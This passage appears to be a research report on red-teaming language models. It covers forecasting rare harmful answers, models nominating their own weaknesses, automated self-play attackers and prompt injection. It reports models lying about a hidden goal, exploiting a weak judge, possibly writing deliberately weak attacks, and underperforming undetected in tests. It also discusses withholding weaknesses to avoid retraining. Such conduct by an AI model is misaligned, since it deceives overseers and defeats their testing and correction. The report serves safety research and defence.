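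Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests, and a straight line means it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a 10⁻¹·⁵ chance, or about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 a 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵ chance, or about 18%. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably have seen no failure, but should expect a serious one among 100,000.

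When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a substantial one, but a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

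These forecasts call for caution. They are based on ten requests, so a slightly different test set can change them. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes much less compute than sampling real answers but may not match the probability that the model gives any harmful answer. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a real deployment may be millions of times larger than the test. The forecasts also assume no distribution shift.

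That last assumption matters because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without any adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to behaviour after release. But with accurate estimates for a set of requests, they could predict both the average and the worst risk on untested requests. Their method also needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simply repeating each request, which makes larger test sets practical.

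### Matching the method to the harm

For common, mild harms, developers should sample ordinary use, because the average over everything users send is what matters and searching for failures doesn't estimate it. If a model gives a certain kind of bad answer 10 times in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies will contain about 20 examples, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 45% and to see what the failures have in common.

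Sampling fails for rare, severe harms because the samples would have to be enormous. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million clean conversations to show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million. Even that rate would mean about 100 failures a day at a billion daily messages. Developers should therefore search for these failures directly, and extrapolate from near-misses to judge which are likely to occur. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can turn up failures so unusual that no user would ever trigger them, or miss real ones because it covered the wrong inputs.

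A model's average failure rate hardly matters against determined attackers, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can use it every time. What matters is the highest failure probability that an attacker with given resources can find. Only red-teaming measures this, and its results apply only to attackers about as skilled and patient as the red team. OpenAI likewise describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

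Past conversations and forecasts based on them cannot cover uses that do not exist yet. When a new model can do more, or a company connects it to new tools, people start asking for things they never asked of the previous model. Williams and colleagues have made some progress with tools by using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. In about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, another model could no longer distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. But people had already given those tasks to the previous model, and the researchers say their results are not evidence that the method would cope with a sudden jump in capability. People, other models or the new model itself would have to devise tests for new uses without any traffic to draw on.

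## Using a model's self-reports in red-teaming

A developer preparing a model for untried uses could ask it where its safeguards are likely to fail. Asking takes little effort, and some of the answer may be right. But models tend to understate their own harmful behaviour, and another model can often predict their behaviour about as well as they can. The developer can therefore use the answer to find areas to test, but not to justify leaving other areas untested.

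### From nomination to repair

A test programme could use such a list in five steps:

1. The model nominates kinds of input on which it might give harmful help, such as requests in a certain language or late in a long conversation.
2. Independent testers write requests of each kind, including some harmless ones, before they see any answers.
3. The testers send the requests to the model in new conversations that contain no trace of the nomination.
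4. A judge scores the answers, and people check its verdicts, including a sample of the answers that it scored as harmless.
5. The developer trains the model on the confirmed gaps, then tests it on new requests of the same kinds and on harmless requests.

The new requests in the last step test whether the repair works beyond the training examples, and the harmless ones test whether over-refusal has increased.

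Developers already do much of this with failures from other sources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds countermeasures and tests again. People inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, and an automated search for ones that work on many requests used over 700,000 hours of processor time. *ReSI* (2026) describes a more automated cycle in which several red-teaming methods attack the current model, and the attacks that produce unsafe answers guide the next round of safety training. Developers could add a model's nominations to these sources without changing the rest of the process.

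### Precision and recall

Testers can score a model's list of nominations by its precision, the share of nominated kinds of request that turn out to be weak, and its recall, the share of all weak kinds that the model nominated. They have to decide beforehand what counts as weak, for example harmful answers to at least 5% of the requests of that kind.

Suppose that testers divide the inputs they care about into 300 kinds, of which 30 are weak. The model nominates 40 kinds, and 12 of those are weak. Then

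precision = 12 / 40 = 30%

recall = 12 / 30 = 40%

Testers who picked 40 kinds at random would find about 40 × 30 / 300 = 4 weak ones, and their chance of finding 12 or more would be below one in 1,000. The model's list is clearly informative, and testers who start with it will find gaps about three times as fast as they would at random. But random choice is a weak baseline, and if testers could find the same 12 with a list compiled from published papers, asking the model would have added nothing.

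Of the 260 kinds that the model did not nominate, 18 (6.9%) are weak, compared with 10% of all 300. A kind's absence from the list is therefore only slight evidence that it is safe. Nominations cannot certify safety, because a developer who tested only the nominated kinds and repaired all 12 gaps would still release a model with 18 others.

Real testers don't know how many weak kinds exist, so to estimate recall they must also test some kinds that the model did not nominate. If they picked 65 of the 260 at random and found 5 weak ones, they would estimate that the model had missed about 20. The true number could plausibly be from about 8 to about 40, which puts recall between roughly 23% and 60%.

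A model can easily score high on precision or recall alone. If it nominates all 300 kinds, its recall is 100%, and if it nominates only one well-known weakness, its precision may be 100%. Testers should therefore fix the number of nominations, and they should define the kinds themselves so that the model can't match many of them with one vague phrase.

This problem affects the proposal in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) to train models to red-team themselves. A model would receive a rule, write an input that should make it break the rule, and then answer that input. It would score 0 if the answer broke the rule and −1 if it did not. The developer could then use the successful inputs for safety training. The score rewards only precision, so a model could score perfectly by repeating one working input. The model could also raise its score by becoming more likely to break the rule,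 so the developer would have to keep the copy that answers fixed. Pres and colleagues recognise the general danger of such degenerate solutions and suggest combining such scores with ordinary training objectives.

### Explaining failures and writing tests

A model may be more useful for explaining why an attack failed than for writing the next one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) studied these two tasks separately, using attacks on agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated business software. Some attacks were direct requests for misuse. Others were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. After each failed attack, one session of the model explained the failure and another wrote the next attack. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated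 software ended up in the harmful state the attacker wanted, regardless of how anyone judged the agent's words.

| Who explained the failure | Who wrote the next attack | Success, direct misuse | Success, prompt injection | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| The target | A separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| The target | The target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

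The target's explanations helped, but its attacks were much weaker than those of a separate session. Refusals explain part of the difference. The model refused on 47.8% of tasks when the target wrote the attacks and on 13.9% when a separate session wrote them from the target's explanations. But one GPT-5.1 agent refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with the model deliberately writing weak attacks, but don't claim to have shown a motive.

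The target probably explained its failures better than the separate session did because it had more information about the attempt, not because it had privileged access to its own workings. Both sessions ran the same model, but the target still had the full context, while the separate session had only a transferred record. When the researchers removed the target's written reasoning from its context, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. An outside critic given the same reasoning might have done equally well.

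These were adversarial tests of agents, and the target explained attacks that had just failed instead of predicting where it was weak, so the results don't measure the precision or recall of nominations. They do support dividing the work as in the five steps above, with the model describing weaknesses and someone else writing the tests. Asking a model to name a kind of input is also a milder request than asking it to write a working attack, so it may refuse less often.

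### Red-teaming models that learn by trial

The main alternative to asking a model about its weaknesses is to train another model to find them. The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026). It learns by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against one another.

Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as a web search, and one of the defenders. The attacker receives a harmful goal and a place where it may insert text or an image. It looks for weaknesses by trying drafts on the defender, which never has to describe those weaknesses itself. The attacker revises its drafts based on the results and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change more than a real attacker could. The defender then continues its task with the inserted material. The attacker earns a reward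 if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task. Reinforcement learning updates both models, so each improvement in one makes training harder for the other.

To build GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In test scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in more cases than human red-teamers had. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

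OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's average success rate across attempts was below 4% in a repeat of the competition scenarios, which were not part of that training. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one class of direct attack, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On the hardest tests, which included strong attacks and whole areas of use that OpenAI had left out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

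GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A smaller experiment provides better evidence for the method. Researchers trained a model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could try out drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender.

GPT-Red is mostly evidence about prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues state that it had received less training on attacks spread over several messages and on content-policy jailbreaks, which try to get a harmful answer out of a chat model. Those are the closest to the safety gaps that matter here, and GPT-5.6 improved little on harmful requests. OpenAI tested it on difficult prompts from real use and reported these shares of acceptable answers:

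| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% |

A simulation of ordinary use also predicted that the model would produce disallowed content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. So although the model resisted prompt injection much better, it did not handle harmful requests better in general.

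OpenAI has since widened the approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth of what it was. It also reports better resistance to jailbreaks, including those by attackers that adapt over several messages and were not used in training.

### Keeping the tests varied

Self-play has the same weakness as the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues, which kept generating questions on one productive topic. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the others.

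*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem, which is that the defender can lose its resistance to old methods as the attacker moves on to new ones. Its system addresses both problems with a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in thinly covered cells, or half the bonus if the attack fails. This rewards new strategies, whereas a bonus for new wording would also reward paraphrases of an old attack.

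To keep the defender from forgetting, the system stores successful attacks and replays them. It estimates how dangerous each one still is:

estimated threat = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

An attack that has worked once starts with an estimated success rate of 2/3. One refusal lowers this to 1/2 and a second to 2/5. The system deletes an attack only when the estimate falls below 0.45 after more than two trials, so one lucky refusal does not remove it. The system also gives older results less weight because the defender keeps changing.

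Yu and colleagues report that this training made models with 7 to 14 billion parameters more robust to unfamiliar attacks without reducing their general abilities. The defender also lost reward for refusing harmless requests, which discouraged it from refusing everything to look safe. But people chose which kinds of harm and styles the grid covers, and the bonus cannot lead the attacker to any they left out.

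The search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also required varied attacks. It found 47 confirmed failures in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 for human experts and 23 for an earlier automated method with the same number of queries. Without the variety requirement, the search fell back on repetitive templates. The comparison covers one model, and the automatic detector was 89% accurate. The categories included data theft and cheating on tasks, so many of the failures were probably not safety gaps.

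The choice of starting point also limits variety. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks built from seed requests stayed close to the seeds in meaning. Having a model write requests from the viewpoint of invented people with different backgrounds produced more variety. The hardest set of these requests drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Those models are now old, and the researchers had kept only requests predicted to defeat six smaller models, so the rates apply only to hard cases selected this way.

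### What each method can miss

Trial-and-error search can find weaknesses that nobody has written about and that the target model can't describe, including those that Chang and colleagues traced to individual training runs. Self-reports are likely to miss these weaknesses, because a model whose knowledge of language models comes only from text would have no basis for listing them.

A search by trial covers only the tasks, goals and scoring rules that its developers built. A self-report isn't limited to these, so it might include a minority language, a profession's jargon or a kind of long personal conversation that the search left out, and testers could then add it to the grid. Collecting self-reports also takes few enough resources to repeat for every new version of a model, while most organisations lack the resources to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red.

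No published study seems to compare the two methods on the same target with the same budget. Such a study should count the gaps that only one method found, because a method that finds fewer gaps may still be valuable if it finds different ones.

The overlap would also help estimate how many gaps both methods missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If two methods work independently,

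estimated total = (gaps found by the first × gaps found by the second) / gaps found by both

Suppose a search finds 15 gaps, self-report finds 12, and 6 gaps appear in both sets. The estimated total is 15 × 12 / 6 = 30. The two methods have found 21 different gaps, so about 9 remain to be found.

### Shared blind spots

That estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same gaps. Suppose there are still 30 gaps, but 10 appear in both the search and the self-report because related models produced both. The estimated total falls to 18. The two methods together have found 17 different gaps, so the testers would believe that one gap remained when 13 did.

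The same danger exists whenever related models serve as finder, target and judge. If a model fails to recognise some kind of harm, a finder from the same family may not test for it, and a judge from that family may score the harmful answer as safe. In the *AutoRed* study, for example, the six models used to select requests came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The program that filtered the requests was a retrained copy of one of those models, and the judge was Llama Guard 2, another Llama model. Diao and colleagues also observed that models from one family tend to fail alike. On one set of attacks, two Llama models each gave harmful answers about 2% of the time, and three Qwen models did so 11% to 28% of the time. Related models are a poor check on one another, though this does not mean that the study's results are wrong.

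The objection is weaker for the finder than for the judge. If a finder related to the target model proposes an input and a person confirms that the answer is harmful, the gap is real. With a poorly chosen finder, testers miss more gaps, but they can catch some of these by adding finders from other companies and people with different knowledge. A judge with the same blind spot as the target is worse, because it can label a harmful answer safe even when somebody has tested the right input.

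Some recent work includes partial safeguards against this. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge during training but GPT-4o for tests with outside attackers, which matters because some of their defenders were Qwen models. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts. Testing with a new attacker can show whether the model has learned only to resist the old one, but the new attacker may share blind spots with the target if the same company trained both.

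Testers can sometimes avoid relying on a model's judgement entirely, as Kang and colleagues did by checking the state of the simulated software. Harmful advice can't be checked this way, so people have to read some of the answers, including some that the judge called harmless, because those would include any harmful answers missed through a blind spot that the judge shares with the tested model.

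### Whether self-reports are honest

A model might also know about a gap and not report it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) shows that this is possible. Its researchers told models to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task, then questioned them about it. They scored the questioning by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Spilling the Beans*, the original model lied about its hidden goal and had an F1 score of 0. After the researchers trained it to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, its score was 0.98, although the training had not involved hidden goals. This result is encouraging about training, but the setting was artificial because the original model was following instructions to hide something. For comparison, the nominations in the example with 300 kinds of input would have an F1 of 0.34.

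OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession about whether the answer followed its instructions and policies. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the original answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. They hypothesize that this will produce honest confessions.

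Early results support this use of self-reports. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

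In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. It attributes most missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as cases where the model failed to recognise its own mistake.

That kind of confusion limits what confessions can reveal about safety gaps, because a model that does not recognise a request as harmful has no reason to confess to answering it. Confessions are more promising for gaps like those Zhao and colleagues studied, in which a model's internal activity represents the request as harmful but the model answers anyway. Red-teamers could request a confession after each answer and have a person review any case where the confession conflicts with the judge's verdict. But a confession concerns an answer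 the model has already given, and OpenAI's tests don't show whether the same training would improve forecasts of future failures.

Nominations of future gaps also lack part of the protection that confessions have. A nomination is meant to help the developer train a behaviour away, so a model that aimed to preserve the behaviour would have a reason not to mention it.

There is little evidence that current models under-report for this reason, but they may be capable of it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. A general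 tendency to give flattering answers, like the one Blandfort and Pawar measured, could also produce incomplete nominations, even if the model isn't withholding anything strategically.

Developers can limit the damage from inaccurate self-reports without knowing why they are inaccurate. If they use self-reports only to add tests, never to remove them, a dishonest model can't get a test cancelled by not reporting a weakness. It could still waste their time by suggesting kinds of input on which it is safe, so they should reserve a fixed part of the testing budget for tests that the model did not influence.

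Developers could also measure honesty by planting a gap. Xiao and colleagues made a model less safe by training it on harmless instructions in a single style. A developer could do the same to a copy of a model, then check whether the copy nominates that style for testing. A failure would not prove dishonesty, because the copy might have no information about what had changed. But if a model often missed planted gaps, its nominations would deserve little of the testing budget.
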